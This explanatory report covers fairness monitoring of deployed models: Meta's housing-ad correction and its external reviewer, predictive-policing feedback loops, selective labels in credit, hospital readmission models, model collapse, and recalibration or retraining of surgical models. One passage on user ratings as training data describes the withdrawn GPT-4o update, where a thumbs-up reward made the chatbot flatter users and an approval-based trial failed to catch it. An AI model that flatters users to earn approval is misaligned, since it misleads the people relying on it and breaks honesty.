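Meta proposed Guidehouse as the reviewer and paid its fees, and the Justice Department consented. For each ad, Meta gave Guidehouse total impressions by group for the eligible audience and for the ad itself. Guidehouse recalculated variance and coverage from these totals and found no difference from Meta's figures on any target. This shows that Meta did the arithmetic correctly, but the check could not reveal errors in the totals because Guidehouse used the same ones as Meta.

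Data on individual users was not available, so Guidehouse invented a set of users and ads, had Meta process them, and compared the results with its own. The comparison showed that the random noise Meta adds to its counts by race to protect privacy had a large effect. Across 30 runs of the invented data, the noise raised the average variance from 5.0% to 6.7% and reduced the share of ads within the 5% limit from 54.2% to 32.9%. On average, the noise makes Meta's results look worse than they are, so it does not explain how Meta met its targets.

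The noise is more worrying for a single ad. The measured variance of one invented ad ranged from 2.9% to 26.3%, although its underlying impressions never changed. VRS also uses noisy counts to adjust bids, so it may sometimes correct an ad that was fine or leave a skewed one alone.

The 2024 report found two further weaknesses in the real data. Some of the samples Meta used to estimate the eligible audience were too small, and the calculations left out some impressions, for instance where a user's sex or location was unknown. Guidehouse calculated that the largest combined effect these problems could have had on coverage was smaller than the margin by which Meta had beaten its targets.

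The reviewer ran no ads of its own and received no information about what ads cost. The settlement entitled it to any information necessary to verify the targets, and a refusal by Meta could be taken to court. But the targets covered only impressions, so the reviewer had little basis for asking how the correction affected advertisers or the number of people an ad reached.

### The 2025 external test

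Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) found a way to measure those effects without Meta's help in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*. They bought pairs of identical ads and labelled one ad in each pair as housing, because they inferred from public statements that this label would switch VRS on. None of the ads was really for housing, because Meta requires advertisers to label real housing ads. They used six different ads, for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product. They ran each one on three audiences to measure race and three to measure sex, which made 36 pairs. Every ad had a budget of $20 and ran for 24 hours.

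The audiences came from North Carolina's voter records, which list race. Meta does not tell advertisers the race of the people who see an ad, so the researchers included only Black voters from some parts of the state and only white voters from the rest. They could then infer each viewer's race from where the ad was shown.

Without VRS, race variance exceeded 10% in all 18 pairs where race was measured. With VRS, it was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. Sex variance needed less correction, since it was below 5% in 15 of the 18 pairs even without VRS.

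These results depend on a baseline that the researchers estimated, because only Meta knows the eligible ratios. They used the average delivery ratios of the ads with VRS switched on, which were 42% Black and 58% white, and 45% male and 55% female. This choice biases the comparison towards finding that VRS reduces variance. Ads tend to lie close to their own average, so the ads with VRS on would have scored fairly well even if VRS had steered them all towards the wrong target.

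Two other figures suggest that VRS still reduced the variance, though the exact size of the reduction is uncertain. The researchers had uploaded equal numbers of Black and white voters, but Meta could match more of the white voters to accounts, which left an audience that was about 43% Black and 57% white. This split is very close to the estimated baseline and does not come from the treated ads. The hair product ad's audience was 60–65% Black without VRS and 43–44% Black with it, so its variance from an even split fell from 10–15 to 6–7 percentage points.

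The correction made advertising more expensive. On average, the ads with VRS reached 9.82% fewer people for the same budget, and the cost per person reached rose by 12.02%. One plausible reason is that VRS bids more for viewers whom Meta's software rates as less likely to click. The two ads in each pair ran on separate audiences so that they would not compete with each other, so they may have faced different competition from other ads. Repeating each experiment on three audiences reduces this problem but does not eliminate it. The added cost could also differ for a long campaign with a large budget.

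The hair product ad was an example of levelling down. Without VRS, Meta showed it mostly to Black people and to women. In four of the ad's six experiments, VRS reduced the number of people reached in both of the groups being compared. In a fifth, one group's reach fell substantially without a matching rise in the other's.

Austin describes VRS as a step towards more equitable ads and cites the reviewer's verification. The external test also found that variance fell. The disagreement is over whether lower variance gives more people a chance to see a housing ad, which neither the targets nor the reviewer measured. Brody reports that Meta also argues more broadly that it shows people the ads most relevant to them and that discrepancies even out at scale. Brody, who used to lead a legal team preparing a case against the company, responds by citing a 1950 Supreme Court ruling on segregated trains,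 which held that a passenger who is refused service gains nothing from similar passengers being served on average.

### What the target allows

Much of the trouble arises because the target counts impressions, and one person can account for many of them. If Meta shows an ad once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman, the impressions divide equally. The variance from an even baseline is then zero, although 100 times as many men as women have seen the ad. Imana and colleagues recommend counting the people reached instead, which Meta already reports to advertisers.

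Coverage also counts every ad equally, whether it has a thousand impressions or a million. Meta could therefore meet the 81% target for race in 2024 while leaving out the largest 19% of ads. Imana and colleagues examined nearly 33,000 political ads from 2024, with 1.3 billion impressions in total. The largest 19% of these ads accounted for 78.9% of the impressions, whereas a random 19% accounted for about 19%. The target for the 5% limit let Meta leave out 39% of ads, and the largest 39% in the sample accounted for 90.3% of impressions.

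Political ads are only a stand-in for housing ads, though the researchers say that Meta's published data suggest a similar pattern. They do not allege that Meta left out the large ads. The reviewer could have found out by comparing the sizes of the ads that met the limit with those that missed it. For future agreements, the researchers suggest separate coverage targets for small and large ads. It would be simpler to calculate coverage as a share of impressions, so that leaving out a large ad would lower coverage as much as leaving out small ads with the same total impressions.

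The target also permits levelling down, because it doesn't set the total number of impressions. Suppose an ad reaches 600 women and 400 men, and the baseline is an even split. Reaching 500 of each would meet the target, but so would reaching 350 of each, which would leave both groups worse off. Imana and colleagues propose requiring that total impressions not fall below their level without VRS. Setting a minimum for each group's reach would be stricter, because one group's reach can fall while the total stays the same.

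They also tested a different correction, dividing the budget. Instead of running one $20 ad with VRS, they ran four $5 ads, aimed separately at Black men, Black women, white men and white women. In 36 further comparisons, this nearly always reached more people in each racial group and each sex, at a lower cost per person. The researchers do not offer it as a finished solution, because equal budgets do not guarantee equal impressions and the number of separate ads multiplies with every feature added. But the result is good evidence that an ad can reach a fairer audience without reaching fewer people.

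Ordinary housing advertisers could not copy the method because they rarely know the race of their audience, and the settlement bars them from targeting by protected characteristics. Meta could divide budgets on their behalf, but it would first have to assign each user an estimated race. The privacy terms it proposed in the settlement would limit those estimates to aggregate measurements. The cheaper correction would therefore require Meta to use race more directly than VRS does.

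### After court oversight

Court oversight was due to end on 27 June 2026. Neither Meta nor the Justice Department appears to have announced an extension or said whether VRS would keep running. The Justice Department's web page on the case lists five reviewer reports, the last covering May to August 2024, although the settlement's timetable had five more review periods ending before oversight did. Guidehouse may have reviewed those periods without its reports being published, because the settlement required it to send them to Meta and the government but did not mention publication. Meta promised in December 2023 to post reports on Austin's page on an ongoing basis, but the page has not been updated since.

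ConductAtlas (2026), a website that tracks companies' policies, confirmed on 9 July 2026 that Meta still required advertisers to label ads in its special categories. This is weak evidence that Meta still uses VRS. The label turns VRS on, but it also limits an advertiser's targeting options, so Meta would have a reason to keep the label even if it had stopped adjusting bids.

Anyone willing to buy ads could repeat the test by Imana and colleagues, which used only tools open to ordinary advertisers and cost $1,440 for 36 pairs of ads at $20 an ad. Repeating it would show whether the housing label still changes who sees an ad, but not what proportion of real housing ads stays within the limits.

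Private lawsuits may take over some of the government's role. Brody describes a case in Washington, D.C., over claims that Meta steers for-profit college ads disproportionately to Black users. The settlement never covered education, so a ruling against Meta could lead to enforceable targets for a new category of ads. In July 2025 the court refused to dismiss the case, but it has so far decided only that the allegations, if proven, would amount to discrimination.

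Meta's job and credit ads suggest what VRS may do without a binding target. Meta voluntarily extended the system to them in October 2023 and has published no coverage targets for them. When Imana and colleagues labelled the hair product ad as a job or credit ad, its audience was 55–60% Black, much closer to the 60–65% without VRS than to the 43–44% with the housing label. Variance stayed above 10% in every run. They tested only one ad on three audiences, which does not establish how the system treats job and credit ads in general. But if VRS is now voluntary for housing ads too, Meta could relax their correction in the same way without having to report it to anyone.

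## How can a model's own decisions distort the data used to check it?

Monitoring depends on records of what happened after each decision. In many systems, the model's decisions determine which events are recorded, so a wrong decision can leave no record showing it was wrong. Training the next model on the same records creates a self-reinforcing loop.

### Predictive policing

Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but past records show 60 incidents in district A and 40 in district B. Each day a model sends the only patrol to the district with the higher count, and only crime that the patrol finds enters the records. If the patrol records one incident a day, the counts after 100 days are 160 and 40. District A's share of recorded crime has risen from 60% to 80%, though its true share is 50%. A team that checked the model against the new records would find its choice correct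 on all 100 days, because nobody was in district B to record crime there.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, analysed a less extreme rule, under which each district's chance of a patrol equals its share of past records. They represent the records as balls in an urn, with one colour for each of two districts. Each day they draw a ball at random, put it back and send the patrol to the matching district. If the patrol finds a crime, they add another ball of that colour. When crime is equally common in both districts, the long-run shares depend only on the starting counts and chance. If district A starts with 60 balls and district B with 40, A's long-run share averages 60% and usually settles between 50% and 70%. However long the patrols continue, nobody could tell from the records that the districts have equal crime.

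Unequal crime rates make the loop worse. If a patrol finds crime on 11% of visits to one district and 10% of visits to the other, in the long run all the patrols go to the first. Ensign and colleagues also simulated two districts of Oakland, California, using estimates of local drug use. The busier district should have received 56.7% of the patrols, but it ended up with all of them.

Residents report crimes regardless of where the patrol goes, so their reports weaken the feedback loop. If reports and patrol discoveries carry equal weight, the paper's formula gives the busier Oakland district a share of about 60%, which is still too high.

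The proposed correction, which residents' reports don't need, is to discard a larger share of what patrols find in the places they visit most. The city keeps each patrol discovery with a probability equal to the other district's share of patrols. If A gets 60% of patrols and B gets 40%, the city keeps 40% of discoveries in A and 60% of those in B. If both districts have equal crime, new records then arrive at the same rate from each, because 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.4 × 0.6, and A's initial lead gradually matters less.

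The correction changes only the input data, so a city could use it with a commercial product whose code it cannot see. Ensign and colleagues tried it in simulations of PredPol, a system used by police in Los Angeles. The patrols then fluctuated around the right split, though individual runs remained noisy. However, the correction discards data. If 90% of patrols go to one of two districts with equal crime, the city discards 82% of the incidents discovered across both. It could instead keep every incident and give less weight to those from heavily patrolled districts.

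The correction assumes that officers find crime, and residents report it, at rates that match the true crime rate in each district. Ensign and colleagues cite considerable evidence that reporting is skewed, and warn that the correction might then fail. The correction also requires some patrols in every district. If the patrol always goes to the district with the higher count, as in the first example, the correction would discard every discovery in A, and there would still be none from B.

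*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier simulation of Bogotá that used models trained on victims' reports. The models predicted fewer hotspots in districts where victims reported less, whatever the actual crime rate.

A simulation of Baltimore suggests that abandoning predictive policing would not remove the feedback loop. Over 300 simulated days, loops appeared both with predictive policing and with traditional hot-spot policing, which sends officers to areas with a lot of past crime. The predictive systems were less biased on average, but their bias grew faster. In some cases, patrols drifted towards White neighbourhoods, so a city cannot assume it knows which group a loop will harm.

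Field evidence is limited. Semsar and colleagues discuss a randomised trial in Los Angeles that compared days when an algorithm chose the patrol areas with days when human analysts did. The trial found no significant racial difference in arrests. It did not examine where patrols became concentrated after long use of the algorithm, which a self-reinforcing loop would change.

### Selective labels

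A lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. In the invented example below, both groups are equally creditworthy.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would repay a loan | 800 | 800 |
| Approved | 700 | 400 |
| Approved and repaid | 630 | 360 |
| Refused, but would have repaid | 170 | 440 |

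The lender's records show that 90% of approved borrowers in each group repaid, so the model appears to work equally well for both. But the model has refused 21% of the creditworthy applicants in group A and 55% of those in group B. The lender cannot calculate either refusal rate because it does not know the values in the second and last rows of the table.

A lender can see that it approved 70% of one group and 40% of another without knowing who would have repaid. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that approval rates do not depend on repayment. The gap is a reason to investigate, but it would look the same if the second group really were less creditworthy. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a similar example from bail decisions. If the people denied bail would not have reoffended, accuracy figures based only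 on those released may be too high.

One response is to use a second model to predict how refused applicants would have behaved. This is cheap, but the second model also learns from approved borrowers. Its predictions can be badly wrong if staff refused people for reasons missing from the data, such as a court judgment.

In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) could test such predictions properly because they had records of loans that a lender had approved at random. Inferring the missing outcomes improved credit models only modestly. Correcting a model's evaluation for the missing applicants was more promising, and raised estimated profit by about 8% when the lender used it to decide how many people to approve. These results concern accuracy and profit, so they don't establish that either method would reveal a fairness gap.

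Random approvals give the most direct evidence. Suppose the lender approves 300 randomly chosen applicants from group B whom the model would have refused. In the example, about 220 would repay and 80 would default, and the lender could estimate the repayment rate to within about five percentage points. At $2,000 per default, the lender would lose about $160,000, less the interest from those who repay. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) describes this kind of sample as very costly because it includes high-risk applicants. Defaulting may also damage the borrowers' credit records.

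The lender could reduce the cost by approving borderline applicants more often than very risky ones. It would still have to give every applicant some chance of approval and record that chance, so that someone approved with a probability of 1 in 50 could represent 50 similar applicants. Courts are much less able to experiment this way, because releasing a dangerous defendant at random could endanger someone else.

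Outside data can be a cheaper way to learn about refused applicants. A credit bureau may know whether someone refused by one lender later repaid another. The first lender would have to pay for the data and have a lawful basis for using it, and the other loan may have had different terms. The data would also leave out people whom every lender refused, who may be the ones most affected by a bias the lenders share.

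Appeals can also reveal mistakes, especially if a successful appeal leads to a loan whose outcome the lender can observe. They take staff time and come only from people willing to appeal. Reviewing a random sample of refusals would include people who don't appeal. But unless the lender then makes the loan, a reversed decision shows only that a reviewer disagreed with the model, not that the applicant would have repaid.

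### When a successful intervention makes a good model look wrong

A hospital usually sees what happens to patients its model flags, but the flag may have changed the outcome. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) examines a model that predicts which patients will have an unplanned return to hospital within 30 days. Doctors can book a follow-up appointment for patients at high risk.

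Suppose 40 of every 100 flagged patients would return if they had no appointment, and an appointment halves that risk. If every flagged patient gets one, 20 return. The measured PPV is then 20% instead of 40%, even though the model identified the right people. If a team retrained the model on these records without accounting for the appointments, it would learn to rate such patients as low-risk, and doctors might stop giving them the appointments that had lowered their risk.

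Unequal care can also create a misleading fairness gap. If 90% of flagged patients in group A get an appointment but only 40% in group B do, the measured PPV is 22% for A and 32% for B. The problem is that B receives less care, but these figures make the model seem less accurate for A.

One solution is to estimate what would have happened without the appointments. If one in ten flagged patients of a certain kind goes without an appointment, each of those patients can be counted ten times in the estimate. This works only if some patients of every kind go without an appointment, and if staff have no unrecorded reason for deciding which ones do. The first condition is more likely to fail when the model is accurate, because doctors then tend to follow it. A hospital could meet both conditions by assigning appointments partly at random, but some high-risk patients would then not get one.

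Another solution needs a model that predicts two risks for each patient, one with an appointment and one without. The monitor compares each patient's outcome with the prediction for the care they received. It raises an alarm if the predictions are too extreme in any chosen subgroup, for instance if patients with a predicted risk of 10% return far more often than that. This method still assumes staff have no unrecorded reasons for their choices, but it does not need untreated patients of every kind.

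Feng and colleagues compared these approaches in simulations, using versions of CUSUM. A monitor that ignored the appointments was the fastest to react when risk rose for all patients, partly because its measured PPV had already dropped at launch, but it could be one of the slowest when the change was more limited. Among the monitors that accounted for treatment, the check for extreme predictions was consistently the most powerful. Assigning appointments at random made little difference to how quickly it detected changes, so a hospital might not need to randomize them.

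An alarm from this check is harder to interpret than a fall in PPV, and may come from a very small subgroup or from a model that was poorly calibrated from the start. The comparison did not involve a real hospital. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of research on predictions that change outcomes, lists a method for testing whether a model caused a shift in its data. That could help a team decide whether to look for a change in the patients or in how doctors use the model.

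### User ratings as training data

Developers often train chatbots on ratings that users choose to give, and the people who rate answers are not a random sample of all users. Suppose group B makes up 10% of users but rates answers only a quarter as often as everyone else, and so supplies 2.7% of the ratings. An update raises approval among other users from 80% to 85% and lowers it in group B from 80% to 50%. Overall approval rises to about 84%. If the developer weights the ratings to match each group's share of users, approval still rises, to 81.5%. The developer would see the harm only in a separate figure for group B, and even that figure could be wrong if the members of group B who rate answers differ from those who do not.

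The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 shows how a rating signal can mislead even without such a gap. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which reward signals score a model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The GPT-4o update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

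A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the new reward signal based on user ratings, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Before launch, some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery, and its other evaluations generally looked good. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version, so the company released it.

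The trial was a weak check because it also relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A model trained to earn approval is likely to do well on a test that counts approval. The testers' doubts came from a different source, so they were more valuable than their small number suggested.

OpenAI's account includes no measurements of gaps between groups and does not describe who rates answers, so it is evidence that ratings can mislead, but not that the update treated any group worse. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, acknowledges that a single default personality cannot suit every preference among 500 million weekly users. A developer could learn more about how preferences differ by asking a random sample of users for ratings and reporting the results by group.

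### Training on model output

Text and images produced by AI models can end up in the training data of later models, and rare cases may disappear in the process. Suppose 1% of records describe a small group, and each new model learns from 200 records generated by the last one. The chance that none of the 200 describes the group is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. Once the group has disappeared, later models trained only on such output cannot recover it. Researchers use the term "model collapse" for the wider loss of variety and quality.

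The way a model generates output also affects how much bias grows. If 70% of the nurses in its training data are women and it generates nurses in the same proportion, the imbalance stays the same. If it always produces the most likely gender, every nurse it describes will be a woman. *Data Feedback Loops* found that the growth of bias depends closely on whether a model's outputs behave like samples from its training data.

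When models are trained on other models' output, minority groups often lose most, but not always. In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) trained chains of image generators, each on the previous one's output. In one dataset of faces, the minority group's share fell to zero. In another, the images deteriorated badly but the balance between groups held.

Wyllie and colleagues trained chains of classifiers, in which each model learned from labels supplied by its predecessor. On two datasets of coloured digits, accuracy fell by 10–15% over 40 generations and the fairness gaps grew. Yet when they checked models against their predecessors' labels, the models appeared nearly 100% accurate and almost perfectly fair. A developer can avoid this mistake by setting aside a human-labelled test set before any model output enters the data.

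A modest imbalance can grow when image generators are trained on synthetic images. In *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) trained generators of chest X-rays on successive rounds of synthetic images. The share of images that appeared to show men rose from 53% to 70% by the fourth generation. Generating more synthetic images did not prevent the shift, and the male share reached 74%. When half of the training images were real, the male share returned to 53%, although the age distribution stayed closer to the original with 75% real images. The loop without real images was a deliberately accelerated worst case, and He and colleagues expect contamination in real hospitals to be more gradual.

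The newest results on language models are mixed. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained a small model on biographies and measured how much its success at identifying people's professions differed between men and women. They then trained it for five rounds on biographies it had partly written itself by continuing human-written openings. The gap score rose from 13.18 to 19.38. Meanwhile, a standard measure of how well the model predicted text improved, but the researchers calculated it on each round's training data, which included the model's own writing. After the first round, the gap had already grown, while the model's score on a general knowledge test had barely changed.

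In a second set-up, the model wrote whole biographies after seeing three human-written examples. The gap score rose to 18.82 in the second round but fell to 13.45 by the fifth. Accuracy at identifying professions also fell, from 80% to 72%, so the gap may have shrunk partly because the model had become worse for everyone. When Proskurina and colleagues instead trained a fresh copy of the original model in each round, the gap remained well above its starting level after five rounds in both set-ups. They studied only gender, and larger models may behave differently.

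In *Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data*, Kattamuri, Vats and colleagues (2025) found that bias can also decline. They repeatedly prompted one model with its own output, without retraining it. On a measure of gender associations in the text, a low initial bias rose from 0.080 to 0.109 over three generations, while a high one fell from 0.273 to 0.203. They conclude that bias moves towards a level typical of the model, though the run with high initial bias ended well above the proposed level of 0.11 to 0.13. A second measure, which counted explicit stereotypes, rose by 71% in the run with low initial bias and hardly changed in the other. Whether monitoring shows that such a loop increases bias can therefore depend on both the starting data and the measure.

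Filtering out poor synthetic data may help, but only if the filter recognises good examples from every group. A hospital that has treated few patients from a minority might judge synthetic records by their similarity to its own patients, and so discard realistic records of that minority. In *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) prove that selecting data against such an incomplete reference speeds up model collapse. In their experiments, building a shared reference from several institutions, without pooling the raw data, reduced the loss of diversity. Human selection is not guaranteed to work either. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) cites research in which retraining on model output, combined with user feedback, amplified a bias in preferences.

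A developer may eventually be able to act before a group disappears. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) proposes a way to forecast the probability that a model's coverage of a rare category will fall below a chosen fraction of its original share. If the probability is high, the developer could add real examples, provided someone has already identified the category as worth tracking.

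## Does updating the model close the gap?

Updating the model narrows some confirmed gaps, leaves others unchanged and occasionally widens one. The most detailed evidence comes from Davis and colleagues, who followed three models over ten years of surgery in US veterans' hospitals.

### Ten years of surgical records

The records cover 1,739,666 operations on about 1.04 million patients, and 91% of the operations were on men. The researchers used the 172,345 operations from 2013 to train three random forests, which are models that combine many decision trees. They trained one each to predict death, an unplanned return to hospital, and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. Race was not an input. They then measured the performance of the original models and updated versions every quarter from 2014 to 2023. They worked from past records, so no patient's care depended on the results.

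An automatic monitor triggered the model's updates. It estimated how often patients with a given predicted risk actually had the complication, and adjusted the estimate as new outcomes came in. The calibration error is the distance between this estimate and the model's prediction. A drift detector called Adwin searched the recent errors for a point after which they were clearly larger; it did not respond to improvements. When it found such a point, it raised an alarm and passed on the newer operations as data for the update.

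A statistical test then chose among four options, preferring the mildest one that worked. The team could keep the model as it was or apply one of three corrections to its scores. The corrections work on the log-odds, which for a predicted risk p is ln(p/(1 − p)):

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

The simplest correction sets b to 1 and shifts every score by the same amount, a. The next also adjusts b, which stretches or compresses the scores. The third replaces the straight line with a curve.

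Suppose only 7% of patients with a predicted readmission risk of 10% return to hospital. The simplest correction would multiply everyone's odds by 0.68, so a patient's predicted risk of 12% would drop to 8.5%. The readmission model flagged patients above 8.8%, so it would no longer flag that patient.

Over the ten years, the readmission model received six updates, the pneumonia model four and the mortality model two. Each update recalibrated the whole model because its calibration across all patients had worsened. The study therefore does not test retraining or any update aimed at a particular group.

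The table shows what happened to four gaps in accuracy, the share of patients whom a model classified correctly.

| Accuracy gap | In 2013 | Original model, 2014–2023 | With updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and white patients, pneumonia | 1.3 points higher for Black patients | Accuracy fell faster for Black patients, and a new gap opened | Both groups improved, but the gap remained |
| Women and men, readmission | 9.6 points higher for women | Widened | Returned almost to its 2013 size |
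| Women and men, mortality | 12.5 points higher for women | Widened | Widened less |
| Women and men, pneumonia | 9.0 points higher for women | Widened | No detectable effect |

Davis and colleagues write in their discussion that the updates eased some of the pneumonia drift between women and men, but they found no effect in their statistical tests. They call the study exploratory. They tested many trends without correcting for the number of tests, though they used a stricter significance level of 1%.

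Even the best result, for readmission, did not make the model equally good for women and men. In 2013 the model was more accurate for women, but the share of readmissions it caught was 14 percentage points lower for women than for men. For pneumonia the difference was 18 points. Accuracy was higher for women because they had fewer complications and the models wrongly flagged fewer of the women without one, but this did not help the women whose complications the models missed. An update that restores the 2013 accuracy gap therefore restores a model that misses a larger share of women's complications than of men's.

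The form of the updates helps explain the mixed results. If a correction applies the same formula to everyone and keeps patients in the same order, it has the same effect on flags as moving the threshold. It can trade false alarms against missed cases, but it can't make the model better at telling which Black patients will develop pneumonia. This trade-off is probably what happened with readmission. The readmission rate fell from 9.3% in 2013 to 7.3% in 2023, so the original model would have ended up flagging too many people. The updates restored its overall accuracy, but the share of readmissions it caught fell below the initial level.

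The monitor also tracked calibration, which hardly differed between Black and white patients. The calibration gap between them was generally stable until 2023, with or without updates, while the accuracy gap in the pneumonia model grew. Tracking calibration separately by race would have missed most of this drift too.

Applying the same correction to everyone also tends to fit the larger group better. Suppose a model overestimates men's risk by 2 percentage points and estimates women's risk correctly. With ten men for every woman, the average overestimate is 1.8 points. Subtracting 1.8 points from every estimate leaves the estimates for men only 0.2 points too high but makes those for women 1.8 points too low.

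The updates to the pneumonia model did not harm women in this way, but they improved calibration more for men. The original model's calibration had worsened for men and held steady for women, which narrowed the gap between them. Updating reversed much of the decline for men, so the gap became wider than the original model's had been in later years. A team that judged the update by this gap alone would have rejected a change that improved the model for men without making it worse for women.

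### Matching the remedy to the cause

Advice on maintaining medical models often favours trying simple corrections first. *Emerging technologies for early risk stratification and precision management* (2026), a review of kidney disease prediction, recommends starting with the simplest recalibration and moving up to partial or full retraining if necessary. This is sensible when a model has got worse for everyone, because simple corrections need less data and are easier to check, but it is a poor guide to closing a gap between groups. Some gaps remained after the surgical models received up to six simple corrections, and a model built to predict the wrong outcome will still do so after full retraining. It is better to choose the remedy based on what caused the gap.

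| Remedy | Evidence that warrants it | Check afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Recalibrate | The model still ranks people well within each group, but its predicted risks are too high or too low | Predicted against observed risk in each group, and how many people it now flags |
| Change a threshold | The scores are reliable, but the cut-off produces an unacceptable gap in the chosen measure | Selection and error rates for each group, on cases that played no part in choosing the threshold |
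| Collect data from the group | Errors for the group keep falling as its share of the training data grows | Error rates on a new sample from the group |
| Relabel | The recorded outcome differs from what the decision is meant to serve, or is less reliable for one group | Scores against a separate measure of the real outcome |
| Reweight | The group's records are sound, but the training data has the wrong proportions | New cases, including groups that the weights did not balance |
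| Retrain | The link between features and outcomes has changed, and the model ranks people less well | Old and new models on the same new cases |
| Restrict the use | The model fails only for people or settings it was not built for | What happens to the people it no longer scores |
| Withdraw | No available correction brings the harm down to an acceptable level | The same fairness gap in whatever replaces the model |

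### Recalibration and new thresholds

A model can still rank patients correctly after its predicted risks have become wrong, and *Progress in sepsis prediction models* (2026) recommends recalibration in that case. To help a smaller group, the team can fit a separate correction for each group, where the law allows it. In the example above, that would remove the 2-point error for men and leave women's scores unchanged.

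*Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025) tested group recalibration on a credit model during a simulated recession. Recalibration reduced the average gap in selection rates by about 2.6 percentage points without making the model worse at ranking applicants. It removes only the part of a selection gap caused by miscalibration, so any part caused by real differences in default rates remains.

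Separate corrections also need enough outcomes in every group. The veterans' hospitals performed about 3,700 operations on women per quarter, and fewer than 40 of those women died within 30 days. A single hospital would have far fewer deaths, so a correction based on one quarter's data would mostly reflect chance.

Changing the threshold is the easiest remedy to apply, because it works on a finished model, even one from a vendor, but it can also widen the gap. Narla tested an automatic tool that chooses a threshold for each group to equalise selection rates. The tool narrowed the gap in nine of the 14 cases where it began above 20 percentage points, but widened it in three of the four cases where it began below 5 points.

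Most of the failures with large gaps were measurement problems. Four of the five disappeared when Narla left out groups with fewer than 30 test records. The fifth came from choosing thresholds on the model's training records. The model, a random forest predicting students' grades, fitted those records almost perfectly, so the thresholds chosen on them did not suit new students. The tool widened the gap from 24 points to 36. When Narla chose the thresholds on records the model had not seen, the gap fell to less than 1 point.

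There are too few near-fair cases to establish a rule, and one of the three gaps that grew did so by only 0.1 points. The clearest harm was in farm loans, where one model's gap between types of business grew from 0.9 to 3.1 points. A team starting with a gap that small would do better to leave the thresholds alone.

A consumer lending case shows why a smaller gap is not enough. The original model predicted default 2.8 times as often for borrowers in the lowest quarter of incomes as for those in the highest. After the change the two rates were almost equal, and Narla counts this as an improvement. But predicted defaults had risen from under 4% of borrowers to about 40% in every income group, although only 20% of borrowers actually defaulted. So at least half of the people the model now flagged had repaid their loans. A lender that refused everyone flagged would have levelled down, turning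 away far more borrowers in every income group.

The fairness constraint may not be the only cause of the error. The tool also changed the objective for setting thresholds, giving equal weight to recognising defaulters and recognising people who repay. That alone would raise the number of flags when defaults are less common than repayments. Narla did not test the new objective without the constraint, so the results cannot separate the two effects. In practice, the error would have been easy to catch, because anyone checking each group's selection rate would have seen it jump.

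### More data, new weights or a new model

A model can work well for a group with few members in the training data, according to a research summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. If the same measurements predict the same outcomes in every group, what the model learns from the majority also applies to the minority. Under-representation matters more when the relationship between measurements and outcomes differs between groups. Some outcomes are also harder to predict in one group than in another, however much data the team collects.

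A team can test whether more data would help before paying for it. It trains the model once with half of the group's training records and once with all of them, then compares the errors on held-out records. If going from 1,000 women to 2,000 cuts the share of women's complications that the model misses from 34% to 30%, another 2,000 will probably help. If the share is 30% both times, the cause is more likely a missing measurement or a faulty label.

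Reweighting is cheaper than collecting new data because it uses records the team already has, but it adds no information. If 50 people are counted ten times each, they influence the model as much as 500 people would, and anything unusual about them is amplified too. New gaps may also appear for other groups, as they did in Amsterdam's pilot.

Unlike recalibration, retraining lets a model learn new relationships, but it will also learn unfair ones. *Analysing the Impact of Data Distribution Shifts on Model Fairness* (Motta, Li and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with 2,000 invented loan applicants. At first, approvals depended only on income, and the model reproduced them perfectly. The researchers then changed the data so that older people tended to have lower incomes and approvals also depended directly on age.

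| Model, tested after the change | Accuracy | Approved, aged 40 or over | Approved, under 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.5% | 36% | 72% |
| Retrained for accuracy | 100% | 25% | 79% |
| Chosen for equal approval rates | 71.8% | 45% | 44% |

Retraining for accuracy widened the gap from 36 percentage points to 53. The third model closed the gap but was less accurate, meaning that it agreed less often with the approvals in the data, which were designed to penalise older applicants. If a real lender's labels were past decisions by staff who distrusted older applicants, the retrained model's perfect accuracy would show only that it had copied those decisions. The third model's lower accuracy would matter more if the labels recorded repayment, so the team needs to know which kind of label it has before it retrains.

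Retraining can also affect groups differently even when nothing in the world has changed. *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (2026) cites research in which repeated retraining on the same features changed predictions more for some sociodemographic groups than for others, a difference that overall measures can miss. As a result, a patient near the threshold could gain or lose a nurse's call for no medical reason. Before releasing a retrained model, a team can count how many people in each group would get a different decision.

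### When the model predicts the wrong thing

The best-known case of a faulty label is the US health algorithm that predicted patients' costs instead of their medical needs. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large academic hospital. The hospital ran a programme of extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses, for people with complex health needs. The hospital automatically identified patients in the top 3% of scores for the programme and asked doctors to consider anyone in the top 45%.

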